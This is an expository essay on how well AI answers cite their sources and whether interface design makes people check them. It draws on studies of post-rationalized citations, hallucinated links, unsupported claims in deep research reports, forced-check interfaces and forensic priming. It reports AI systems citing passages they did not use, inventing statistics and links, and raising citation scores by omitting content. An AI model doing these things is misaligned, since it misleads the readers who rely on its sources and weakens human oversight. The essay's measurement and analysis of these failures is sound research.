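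- A statement has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, taken together, support it. Otherwise its recall is 0.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if the passage alone does not support the statement and the statement's other citations support it without that passage.

An answer's score is the average over its statements or its citations. Suppose the insurance adjuster asks a search tool whether the traffic light at the junction was working, and gets an answer with three sentences and four citations, A to D.

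| Sentence | What the cited passages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light failed at 8:10 and worked again from 11:40. | A, the city's fault log, gives both times. B, a news item, gives only the failure at 8:10. | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| The collision happened at 9:30. | C, the police report, gives 9:30. | 1 | C: 1 |
| The van had right of way. | D, the traffic code, says that all drivers must stop when a light is out. | 0 | D: 0 |
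| Average | | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |

Citation B scores 0 because the news item doesn't support the whole first sentence and the fault log supports it on its own. If the log gave only the time when the light came back on, the sentence would need both passages. A and B would then each score 1, and precision would rise to 75%.

An adjuster might well welcome the news item as independent confirmation of the failure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks citations that support part of a statement. Recall is just as strict, since a sentence with three facts scores 0 if its sources support only two of them.

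### What the two scores miss

Suppose the fault log also records that a police officer was directing traffic from 8:45. That could decide who was to blame, but leaving it out of the answer lowers neither score. A system can also raise its scores by leaving statements out. Deleting the sentence about right of way raises recall from 67% to 100% and precision from 50% to 67%. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the system copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. Its citation scores were almost perfect, though the answers left out much of the requested information. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately, by comparing the answer with a list of expected facts, which an adjuster with a real question doesn't have.

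A poor choice of source doesn't lower the scores either. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026), a small model wrote 63 research briefs, each on the topic of a real machine-learning paper. The works cited in that paper counted as the right sources. In one condition the model received those works, and in the other it had to use what a search program found. With 1,500 characters of each source in the prompt, an automated checker judged that the sources the model cited supported 58% of the claims in both conditions. But when the model used search results, it cited only about 40% of the right sources, and roughly a third of the sources it cited were not in the original paper's references. Some of those may have been good sources, since authors don't cite everything relevant. Even so, a support score alone would not have distinguished the two sets of briefs.

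The scores also do not detect a false source. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed dates in retrieved passages and then asked models questions about them. One model wrote that Apple released the first iPhone on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The answer matched the altered date, so a reader who checked it only against those passages would have accepted it.

### Whether the model used the passage

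A passage can support a statement that the model would have written without it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from its training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also influenced the model in producing it. When the model writes first and a program adds the citations later, the citations are unfaithful by design because the passages can't have influenced the statements. When the model cites while writing, a citation may or may not be faithful, and the text looks the same either way.

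Wallat and colleagues devised a planting test to look for the difference. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, and real search questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The model first answered each question from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase to which the model had attached a citation, typically two to four words such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They ran the question again and recorded whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase. A phrase with no facts around it supports nothing, so they took such a citation as a sign that the model was matching words.

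The result depended heavily on where they planted the phrase. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. According to the paper's summary, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the highest of the three rates at which a planted phrase attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that the model added after the fact. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so in some cases the altered passage may have been cited alongside the original source instead of replacing it.

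### The September 2026 reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, with about 500 questions from each of four datasets. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted phrase could gain a citation only by replacing the original one. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

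They also added a control that the original test lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted phrase, so they compared the two conditions:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(cites the passage | phrase not planted)

For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate must be zero because removing the phrase restores the original prompt. The model ran without randomness, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions (52 of 371 sentences), 9.1% and 14.8% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. For passages from unrelated questions, the researchers had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2%.

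The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the new answer, the raw rate was between 79% and 90%. They had chosen these passages because the model cited them, so the rate without any planted phrase was 100%, and the high raw rate is not evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, the attributable rate was between 11% and 20%. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted phrase itself, so their 55% may not have this problem.

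On Natural Questions, the rate for relevant but uncited passages fell from 57% in the original to 14% in the reproduction. The control rate was zero, so subtracting it explains none of the difference. Part of the difference comes from how each team counted. Wallat and colleagues kept only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the old phrase reappeared in the new answer. If none of the excluded cases would have counted as a hit, the 57% becomes 36% to 40% of all cases. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the different model, the rule of one citation per sentence, and longer planted phrases. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers, and none of them did better.

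Both versions of the test may exaggerate the problem, because the altered passage does contain words from the answer. The Batman summary was already about the Joker, and adding "Heath Ledger plays the" nearly completes the claim. A model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan note this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies.

Abbas and colleagues avoid that ambiguity by changing the fact instead of moving the words. When the same date appears in a passage and in the model's answer, they replace it with a false one throughout the passages and ask again. A model that gives the false date must have used the passages, while a model that repeats the true date relied on memory. Across six open models, tested on 800 questions each, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B,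 the model in Khan and Bhuyan's study, it was 8.2%. The four larger models cited sources about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages.

These rates also depend on details of the test. In an early version, the researchers changed the dates in the passages but left the original dates in the titles, where the model could still read them, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7%. The rate also varied with the size of the change, from 4.6% when a date moved by two to five years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably showing good judgment, so 4.6% is probably the better estimate of how often this model ignores its sources. On the evidence so far, unfaithful citation is common enough to matter but much rarer than "up to 57%" suggests.

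### Why use matters to someone who can only see support

A checker who opens a cited passage can see whether it supports the statement, but not whether the model used it. For a single sentence, this often makes no difference. If the fault log records the light working again from 11:40, the adjuster can rely on that time even if the model guessed it first.

Whether the model chose a citation to fit its answer matters more when its sources disagreed. Suppose a doctor asks a search tool for a drug dose, and the retrieved passages include an old guideline and a revision that halves the dose. The model gives the old dose, which it learned in training, and cites the old guideline because it matches. The doctor opens the link, finds the stated dose and has no reason to look further. Every citation in the answer passes the support test, but because the model chose the citation to fit the answer,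 their agreement is weak evidence of what the sources as a whole recommend. To catch this, the doctor would have to see the passages that the model retrieved but did not cite.

A person checking the sources can more easily catch an answer from the model's memory when it contradicts all of them. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, any answer from memory cited passages that no longer contained the stated date. A careful reader would have noticed the mismatch, but the automated support checkers they tried did not. Wallat and colleagues add that faithfulness matters most in fields like law and medicine, where the documents are complex and it is hard to judge whether a passage supports a statement.

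### How often the links fail

Three studies from 2026 measured failures in systems that people use. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so the rates are more useful for showing what kinds of failure to expect than for judging any current product.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the links in AI answers work. The links came from answers that ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems gave to 100 research questions. Two of the systems were "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports. The paper reports a total of 53,090 links for this test, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.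 The researchers classed a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

Between 5% and 18% of links were dead, depending on the system, and between 3% and 13% were hallucinated by this definition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rates of both, and it also cited the most, with 113 links per question. OpenAI's agent had 10% dead links, but about two-thirds of those pages had once existed. In a larger sample of 168,021 links from three models across 32 academic and professional fields, 8% were dead, ranging from 5% in business to 11% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17% of healthcare links were dead. The paper describes its hallucination rates as lower bounds, but the method wrongly counts a real page as invented if the page has disappeared and the archive never saved it.

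Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead ones fell below 1% for each model. A tool like this can't establish whether a working link supports the claim, because someone or something has to read the page.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined that harder question in 14 models, using 130 research queries. A program extracted each claim and its link from the models' reports and fetched the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim. The researchers calibrated this judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. In the results for seven of the models, pages failed to support the claim more often than links failed to work.

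| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will nearly always find a real page on the right topic, but learn little about whether the claim is correct. At GPT-5.4's error rate, about 21 of the 40 cited claims in a report would lack support in their sources. A reader who checks 70% of the claims and notices 60% of the unsupported ones among those would catch about nine and miss the other 12. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored below their predecessors, so newer models weren't reliably better.

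The true rates may be somewhat better than these. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and an unsupported claim can still be true. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. Each model may also have been tested on fewer than 130 queries. One model produced a cited report for 83.3% of queries and another for 96.7%, and these percentages are possible with 30 queries but not with 130.

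Models that could search more made fewer claims that their sources supported, as a share of all their claims. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, mostly searches and page visits, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. A long list of references may therefore make a report look more trustworthy even when fewer of its claims are supported.

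### Where the error enters

Many deep research systems divide the work among AI agents, and an error can enter at each handover. In AI-Q, an open system from Nvidia, searcher agents collect material from the web, researcher agents turn it into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q and two similar open systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 research requests. They used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to check whether the cited sources supported each sentence that needed a citation. The sources supported 59% of these sentences in AI-Q's reports, 29% in MS-Agent's and 7% in TrajectoryKit's.

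The researchers then traced each failure back through the system. Starting with the orchestrator, GPT-5 mini compared the faulty sentence with the material that the agent had received, and sorted any mistake into one of four types:

- the agent's material did not support the sentence (a hallucination);
- the sentence relied on material that had no citation;
- the material had citations, but the agent dropped them all;
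- the agent kept some citations but left out others that the sentence needed.

If the orchestrator had made no mistake, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the material and repeated the comparison. To test the method, graduate students classified 50 sentences by hand, and GPT-5 mini's labels matched theirs in 76% of cases.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, and about 70% of those were citation mistakes. In these cases the system had found material for the statement but didn't pass on a complete link to it. A checker who follows the remaining links finds no adequate support and has to search for the source or delete a sentence that may well be correct. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, made more serious errors. Hallucinations made up 95%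 of them, and the system often attached a precise but invented statistic to a real source.

The tracing method probably overstates the orchestrator's share of the mistakes because it works backwards and stops at the first one it finds. If a researcher agent invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's work separately, AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of sentences and its orchestrator in 31%.

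Based on these findings, the team tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 requests. Replacing the researchers' notes with exact snippets from the cited pages raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised it to 69.6%. Both gains are only slightly larger than the standard errors of three to four percentage points. With either change, the cited sources still did not support about three in ten of the sentences that needed a citation.

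## Whether interface friction makes people check

Even a link to the right passage helps only if someone follows it, and nothing makes people do so when checking is optional. Designers can make checking easier, or they can add friction so that users can't finish without checking. To predict which will work, they need some idea of why people skip checks. The simplest explanation is that checking takes time and usually turns up no errors.

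### When a check is worth the time

A person who weighs the costs of a check against its benefits will make it when

e × d × L > c

As before, e is the error rate before review and d is the detection rate. L is the loss from a missed error, measured in time, and c is the time checking takes.

Suppose 5% of the insurance summaries are wrong, the adjuster finds 60% of errors when checking, and each missed error takes the adjuster 30 minutes to repair later. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 30 minutes, or 54 seconds. It is worth making if a time-stamp lets the adjuster jump to the passage and hear it in 20 seconds, but not if the adjuster has to search the recording for two minutes. If only 1% of the summaries are wrong, a check saves about 11 seconds, so the adjuster skips it even with the time-stamp.

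A more accurate AI system can therefore leave more errors in the finished work. With the 20-second check, the adjuster stops checking once the error rate falls below about 1.9%. At an error rate of 2%, the adjuster checks every summary and 0.8% stay wrong. At 1.5%, the adjuster checks none and 1.5% stay wrong. Checks and repairs together then take the adjuster 27 seconds per summary instead of 34, but the drivers whose claims depend on the summaries are worse off because more summaries stay wrong.

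The adjuster also counts only their own losses. If each error costs the insurer, the driver and everyone else involved a total of ten hours, a check is worth 18 minutes to the whole group but only 54 seconds to the adjuster. An insurer may therefore have good reason to require checks that adjusters would not choose to make.

Research on reliance broadly supports this model. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarizes five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations of the AI's advice reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that people accept wrong advice less often when the benefit of a correct answer is large. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American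 chatbot users, and 39% said that high stakes prompted them to double-check an answer. One of the eight people they interviewed admitted to probably not checking a source when in a rush.

Most of this evidence comes from small, well-defined decisions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies mainly used multiple-choice questions with one right answer. Someone reviewing a long report has to decide whether to check and which of its many statements to check, and may have little idea what consequences a mistake in any of them would have.

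### Making checks cheaper or compulsory

The inequality suggests two opposite strategies. A designer can lower c, for instance with time-stamps, so that more checks are worth making. Or the designer can make skipping impossible, so that the adjuster has to check even when it isn't worth the time.

Software can only force people to take actions it can detect. Suppose the two-minute check involves 100 seconds of finding the right place in the recording and 20 seconds of listening. The insurer's software won't accept a signature until the adjuster has found the place, but it can't detect whether the adjuster then listens. At an error rate of 5%, listening is worth 54 seconds, more than the 20 it takes, so the adjuster listens. At 1%, it is worth only 11 seconds, so the adjuster finds the place and signs without listening, and the insurer pays for 100 seconds of work on every summary that catches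 no errors.

Opening a source, reading it and catching an error are therefore three separate outcomes, though studies often treat one as a sign of another. The checking rate v depends on the first two, because nobody can compare a summary with a recording they opened but didn't play. Suppose adjusters open 70% of recordings by choice and listen properly to 90% of those, so v is 63%. The insurer then makes them open every recording. If they listen properly to only a tenth of the ones they would have skipped, v rises to just 66%, even though the software logs 100% of recordings as opened.

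### Moving sources closer to the text

One way to lower the cost of a check is to change where the sources appear. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, asked 372 people to write a short argumentative essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot that cited web pages. Each person used one of four displays:

- a collapsible list, which hid the source details behind a button;
- hover cards, which showed a source's title, website and a short excerpt when the pointer rested on its citation;
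- a footer, which listed all the cards at the end of each answer;
- an aligned sidebar, which placed each card beside the sentence that cited it.

With any display, people could also click to read the source itself. The averages per person were:

| Display | Times a person opened a source | Total reading time | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 4.5 | 69 seconds | 5.4 |
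| Hover cards | 1.2 | 23 seconds | 5.4 |
| Footer | 2.2 | 41 seconds | 5.5 |
| Aligned sidebar | 2.6 | 52 seconds | 5.5 |

People with hover cards could glance at sources most easily, but they read the least. They put about five citations in their essays and opened a source about once. The excerpt on the card may have given them enough information, or it may only have made the source look worth citing. He and Liu suggest that people who deliberately open a source are more committed to reading it. But people with the collapsible list may have clicked just to find out what a source was.

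The average visit to a source lasted between 7 and 12 seconds, depending on the display, which is long enough to find a sentence but not to read an article. A few readers account for much of the total reading time, since the standard deviation was two to three times the average for every display.

The researchers had an AI system grade the essays for critical thinking, but did not test whether any display helps people catch errors. Compared with the collapsible list, the sidebar was associated with lower grades when the chatbot cited few sources and higher grades when it cited many. Based on the published coefficients, the association reversed at roughly 18 citations over the whole conversation, and the average conversation had about 26. The display had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot. All participants had to cite at least four sources and watch a video on how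 to use them, so people working without such rules would probably open fewer sources.

### Matching claims for the reader

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does part of the comparison for the reader. It splits an AI answer and the scientific papers behind it into single claims and matches them, so the reader can see which of the answer's claims the papers support. Unlike ordinary source links, it also shows which relevant claims the answer left out.

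Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used PaperTrail to edit an AI-written draft of about 300 words on Mars missions. They edited another draft with a standard interface, which showed the source text behind a sentence when they clicked on it. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't edit more with it. The researchers scored reliance from 0 to 1, where 1 means a person left the draft's wording unchanged. Average reliance was 0.73 with the standard interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also found PaperTrail significantly less usable, and one called it cluttered on a small laptop screen.

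Over half of them mentioned lack of time. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow to respond. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". In terms of the model, PaperTrail seems to have raised people's estimate of the error rate without making it easy enough for them to act on their doubts.

However, the edits can't show how much people checked. Someone who checks every claim against its source and finds no errors will leave the draft unchanged, as will someone who never checks. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some of them for spending less than ten minutes on each task without using the interface. That makes sense for evaluating a tool, but it removes people who skipped checking altogether, whose behavior forced checks are meant to change.

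### Making errors easier to find

A better display can also raise d, so each check finds more. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 students ten AI-written solutions to school maths problems and asked them to find any mistakes. Some students read plain text. Others stepped through the solution as highlighted segments, lines of simple code or a diagram of connected quantities.

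Students with plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with 85.6% for those with the diagram. These scores are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained a mistake. A student who marked every solution as incorrect would have scored 90%, more than the average for any display. A better measure is how often students identified the faulty step, which rose from 66% with plain text to 85% with the diagram. Students with the diagram took 58 seconds per solution and those with plain text took 65, but the difference was not statistically significant.

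If the adjuster's detection rate rose by the same 19 percentage points, from 60% to 79%, a check at an error rate of 5% would be worth 71 seconds instead of 54. But the experiment did not test whether people would choose to check, because the students were assigned to find mistakes. They also had everything they needed on the screen, while the adjuster has to go to a recording.

Marking doubtful passages saves people a different kind of effort, which is deciding where to look. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a program that ranks the most doubtful passages in a long AI answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Eighteen people used it on one text and used a simpler display on another, which labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to make five checks on each text.

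With U-Lens they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the work less mentally demanding. The clearest benefit was in choosing what to check. Only 3% of their checks were on passages that contained no error, compared with 35% when they had the simpler labels. Their verdicts on the passages they checked were correct 72.5% of the time, against 62.5% with the labels, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

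People may gain part of that benefit by checking the unmarked text less carefully. One participant admitted not reading it very carefully. Another said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". If a program marks 80% of the errors and its users check only the marked text, they will miss at least 20% of the errors.

A confidence label is a simpler kind of marking, and it may change people's opinion of an answer without leading them to check it. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. Some screenshots had a label such as "high confidence", while others had source icons or nothing extra. People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right. Among those who saw a statement of confidence, correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. High-confidence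 answers also averaged 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, even though the researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right. The uninformative label thus affected ratings as much as the answer's actual accuracy did. Participants saw only a screenshot, so they had no source to open, and the experiment can't show whether such labels lead people to check.

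### Forcing people to think

The opposite strategy began outside computing. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and compulsory pauses. A doctor may, for example, have to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing when they are meant to make a person think instead of accepting the first plausible answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested interface friction with AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with a simple explanation. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the recommendation or ask to see it. These forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Forcing also helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy demanding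 mental work, more than those with a low one, who were presumably the most likely to accept an answer without thinking.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is reasonable when the decision takes seconds. The insurance adjuster would have to listen to the whole call and write a summary before seeing the AI's version, which would use up all the time the AI was supposed to save. These designs also don't make anyone check a source. People can compare their own answer with the AI's, but both might contradict the recording.

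Later results are less consistent, and leaving more work to the user does not always help. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. None of the three forcing designs reduced the bias from AI recommendations, and they did particularly badly among people low in need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* also describes showing people only part of the AI's solution. This reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked even better.

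### Forcing questions about AI drafts

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer work. They asked 214 people to review five AI drafts, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. Each draft came with its source material and the plan that the AI had followed. In three of the five tasks, the researchers had put a mistake in the plan that carried over into the draft, such as a missing step. Participants gave an initial opinion, answered a forcing question and then wrote their final feedback. The groups differed only in the question:

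- The assumptions group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted there.
- The what-if group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A combined group answered both questions.
- The control group clicked a button marked "Proceed".

The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the mistake or correctly found none. The assumptions group was significantly more accurate than the what-if group and missed fewer mistakes, but neither differed significantly from the control group in this direct comparison. The comparison supports asking about assumptions over asking what-if questions, but it doesn't show that either is better than asking nothing.

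In a further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and between tasks, the assumptions question seems to have done harm: the estimated odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower in the assumptions group than in the control group. This result is doubtful because the rest of the analysis also reverses the unadjusted figures. Without adjustment, the groups ranked from most to least accurate were assumptions, combined, control and what-if, and people did worse on the tasks with planted mistakes. After adjustment, the ranking is reversed, and people appear to do better on the tasks with mistakes. The adjusted analysis probably counted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions group did do better than the control group. The paper's summary presents the assumptions question as the most effective, but the published numbers can't establish this until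 someone resolves the contradiction.

The forcing questions did not significantly change the overall workload people reported. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both questions and the plain button, half preferred the assumptions question, but one found it "more annoying than helpful", and another complained that the what-if question interrupted their thinking. In the main experiment, people rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate, so users' opinions of a forced check are a poor guide to whether it works.

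The interviews also provided some evidence that a question about the draft can lead people to the source without telling them to open it. Participants often went back to the source material while answering a question, even if they had barely looked at it earlier. The software accepted any answer, so people could have clicked through without thinking. In the main experiment, though, many people in the assumptions group examined more steps than they had to. The researchers offered a bonus for good feedback, which gave them a reason to take care.

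### Showing the evidence before the answer

An interface can also force a check by holding back the AI's answer until the user has seen the evidence. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system the team built to do this for food scientists, using a database of relationships between foods, chemicals and diseases that a program extracted from scientific papers. In an earlier trial of a standard chat interface, five students tended to read the answer first and then look for evidence that matched it. One student checked "a couple of strings of information" and decided that the answer looked right.

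VArify shows users the evidence before the answer. They first see a short summary of the retrieved evidence beside a diagram of the relationships. To see the answer, they must tick a box to confirm that they have read the summary and looked for mistakes in the diagram. This could reduce priming, since people look at the evidence before the answer can influence what they notice there. But a language model also writes the summary, and if the summary leaves something out, users may start with a false picture of the evidence.

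Six food-science researchers each tried the system for about an hour. One looked for answers in the diagram before ticking the box, as the designers had hoped. Another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. One researcher doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The source passage described an experiment in which scientists injected curcumin into the berries.

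That is an example of a person catching an error by reading a source, but it doesn't show that the delay was the reason they caught it. The researcher already knew enough about food to find the claim improbable, and the study had no comparison group. Lee and colleagues did not measure errors caught, time or workload in a way that allows comparison, and they don't claim that the system improves checking. The tick box relies on the user's word, so it unlocks the answer whether or not they have looked at the diagram.

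### When the prompt becomes routine

All of these experiments tested people in a single session, usually about an hour or less. An insurance adjuster might see the same prompt thousands of times a year. How people react to a new prompt may not reliably predict how they react to it months later, partly because they learn from their own checks.

Adjusters don't know the true error rate, so they have to estimate it from the errors they find. If the error rate (e) is 5% and checks catch 60% of errors (d), a check reveals an error only 3% of the time. An adjuster who makes 30 checks has a 40% chance of finding nothing, and might sensibly conclude that the software doesn't need checking. Planting known errors, as some police-report software does, would let adjusters find errors more often.

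People can also stop noticing a prompt because they have seen it so often, which psychologists call habituation. Much of the research on it concerns computer security warnings. In a study published in 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements as they viewed warnings over five days. Attention to a warning fell as it was repeated and recovered only partly from one day to the next. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was smaller when their appearance kept changing.

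Extra steps may help people avoid clicking out of habit, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other design differences. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. When a website's security certificate had a problem, users clicked past 70% of the warnings in Google Chrome and 33% of those in Mozilla Firefox. Firefox required more clicks to continue, but its warnings also looked different. It also remembered the sites a user had already accepted, so its users may have seen fewer repeated warnings about sites they knew to be harmless.

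Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, create a similar problem when they ask permission before changing files or running commands. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. This doesn't prove that users approved without reading, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 93% if that share of the requests were harmless. To measure attention, researchers would need to know how many of the harmful requests users approved.

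Anthropic also reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently stopped approving each step and were watching for trouble instead. A company that counted only approvals would record a drop in oversight and miss the increase in interruptions.

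These results suggest that a question specific to each text, like the ones Ghosh and colleagues used, might hold people's attention longer than a tick box that is the same every time. Nobody yet knows how much longer, because few studies of forced source checks last more than one session. Lee and colleagues expect that people will eventually bypass trivial interruptions, and they call for longer studies of habituation. A useful study would plant known errors in several weeks of ordinary work, with and without a forced check. It would then compare how many errors people catch, and how long they look at the sources, in the first week and the last.

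## How reading the draft first changes what people find in the source

An adjuster who listens attentively to the recording can still miss an error, because reading the AI summary first has shaped what they expect to hear. This lowers the detection rate (d). Much of the evidence for this effect comes from forensic phonetics, where researchers study how transcripts affect people listening to covert police recordings.

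### How words on a page change what people hear

Psychologists call this effect priming. Words that people have just read or heard shape what they perceive next, and speech is especially open to this because the sound alone rarely determines which words the speaker used. Fraser and Loakes explain in *Acoustic injustice* (2020) that speech is a continuous stream with no gaps between words, and that each sound varies with its neighbours. The "s" in "sue", for example, differs slightly from the "s" in "sea". Listeners usually can't identify a word cut from a recorded conversation and played alone, even if it was perfectly clear in context. They normally use their expectations of what the speaker will say to supply what the sound lacks, without noticing that they do so. That is why people hear "recognise speech" rather than "wreck a nice beach", which sounds almost the same.

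Accurate expectations make speech easier to understand. Inaccurate ones lead people to hear the wrong words with confidence, rather than making the speech harder to understand. This happens even when people know about the effect. Fraser's *Forensic Transcription* gives the example of the comedian Peter Kay, who tells his audience that a pop lyric is "just let me staple the vicar" and then plays it. The actual words are "just let me state for the record", but the audience hears Kay's version even though they know it is wrong.

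In the insurance call, an expectation could easily hide the error, because the driver's "I didn't see the van" differs from "I did see the van" by only one unstressed syllable.

### A phrase from a murder trial

A covert recording was central to an Australian murder trial. The defendant had made some kind of pact with the killer, and was equally guilty of the murder if they had agreed to commit it together, but guilty of a much less serious crime if they had only agreed to conceal it. A detective transcribed one whispered, barely audible passage as "at the start we made a pact". The jury convicted the defendant of murder, and the defendant was sentenced to thirty years. The phonetician Helen Fraser examined the recording after the trial and concluded that its sounds did not fit the detective's phrase at all.

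In *The power and persistence of contextual priming*, Fraser and Stevenson (2014) tested the phrase on new listeners in two experiments. Participants heard an excerpt with no transcript, then again with the detective's version and with alternatives. In one experiment, participants knew nothing about the case, and none of them heard anything like the phrase until the researchers suggested it. Even then, the suggestion had only a weak effect. The other experiment began with a story resembling the trial, and a majority accepted the phrase. Fraser describes the reasoning as circular, because the story made the transcript believable and the transcript then seemed to confirm the story.

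Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, went further and used an invented phrase, "Adelaide bank account", chosen because a few syllables in another part of the same recording vaguely suggested it. Seventy-six native English speakers first listened to one minute of audio as often as they liked and wrote down what they heard. One wrote the full phrase, and 19 wrote "bank account".

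Fraser then asked 37 of them to listen again and find "Adelaide bank account". Twenty-five said they definitely heard it where the syllables occurred, and the other 12 thought they did. The remaining 39 people looked for the detective's phrase instead, and 11 of them said they definitely heard it or thought they heard it in the expected place. When people had another chance to transcribe the audio, 30 in the Adelaide group tried, and 24 of them wrote out the whole invented phrase.

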